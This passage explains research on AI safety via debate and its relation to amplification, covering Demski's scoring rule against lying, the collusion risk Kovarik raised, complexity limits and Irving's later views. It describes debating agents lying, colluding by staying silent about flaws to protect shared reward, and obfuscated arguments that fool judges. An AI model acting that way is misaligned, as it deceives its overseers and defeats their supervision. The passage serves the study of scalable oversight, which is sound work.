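In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks two AIs what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes.

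The judge scores each statement as if nobody will refute it. A convincing refutation earns 1 point, and the agent it refutes loses 2, so both agents finish this debate with −1. The larger penalty is meant to make an agent give up honestly instead of replying with a lie. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends after any statement, and that the other agent always exposes a lie when it can. A lie would gain 0.1 points on average if the penalty were 1, because the liar sometimes has the last word, but it loses 0.8 on average when the penalty is 2.

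This game isn't zero-sum, so it gives up some of debate's protection against collusion. Vojtech Kovarik, who had made a similar case for debate, argued that the rewards must stay fully opposed, because otherwise an agent might keep quiet about a flaw to protect the two agents' combined reward. Demski accepted that this could happen in his game if the agents were not already honest. After a long exchange with Shah, he conceded that he had little argument for abandoning zero-sum rewards. Shah had claimed that Demski's assumptions implied the weak form of factored cognition, but conceded that they did not seem to.

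Demski's argument does not need amplification's main assumption, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. In the 2018 theorem, each extra round lets the judge settle harder problems, up to PSPACE. In Demski's version, the extra rounds only expose dishonest arguments, so the judge can settle the problems whose solutions she could check herself, which correspond to NP. He suggested handling harder problems by letting the judge open further debates on parts of the question and using the previous generation of debaters to help train the next, which is amplification with debaters as the assistants.

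### Where the methods have met since

Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate was "pretty closely related" to amplification. Irving had gone further in 2019, calling debate a version of amplification.

Debate and amplification overlap most if developers train debaters the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero. An agent would run many debates with itself before answering, and training would teach it to give the improved answer immediately. One reader of the 2018 paper noted that this makes debate a kind of amplification, with the simulated debates replacing the person and her assistants. Irving suggested in 2019 that a finished system could play 1,000 debates on a question to get a more accurate answer.

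Debate has also restored part of the role the human has in amplification. The 2018 judge listens and then decides, while the person in amplification asks questions throughout. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving said that having only the machines talk was "just not the right thing to do", because people need to ask for clarification and say what they currently believe. He had seen the problem in an informal debate about quantum computing, where he argued for the true answer. The judge misunderstood how he had framed the question, nobody noticed, and the honest side became much harder to argue.

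Irving expected a well-trained debater to ask for the judge's opinion without being required to, since an agent that waits for the verdict may learn too late that the judge has misunderstood it. As in amplification, a person would ask the questions in such a debate, but an opponent could still point out what she had failed to ask. By then Irving described debate in its most general sense as models that criticise themselves, and said he was much surer that such models would exist than he was about the rest of the design.

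Combining debate with amplification would not remove the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. In a June 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving told Reed that such arguments can produce wrong answers in any method of scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems stronger than their overseers. Barnes's team met the problem when people debated physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. In amplification, an assistant that can't find the flaw in an argument can't warn the person relying on it, just as a debater who can't find the flaw can't warn the judge.
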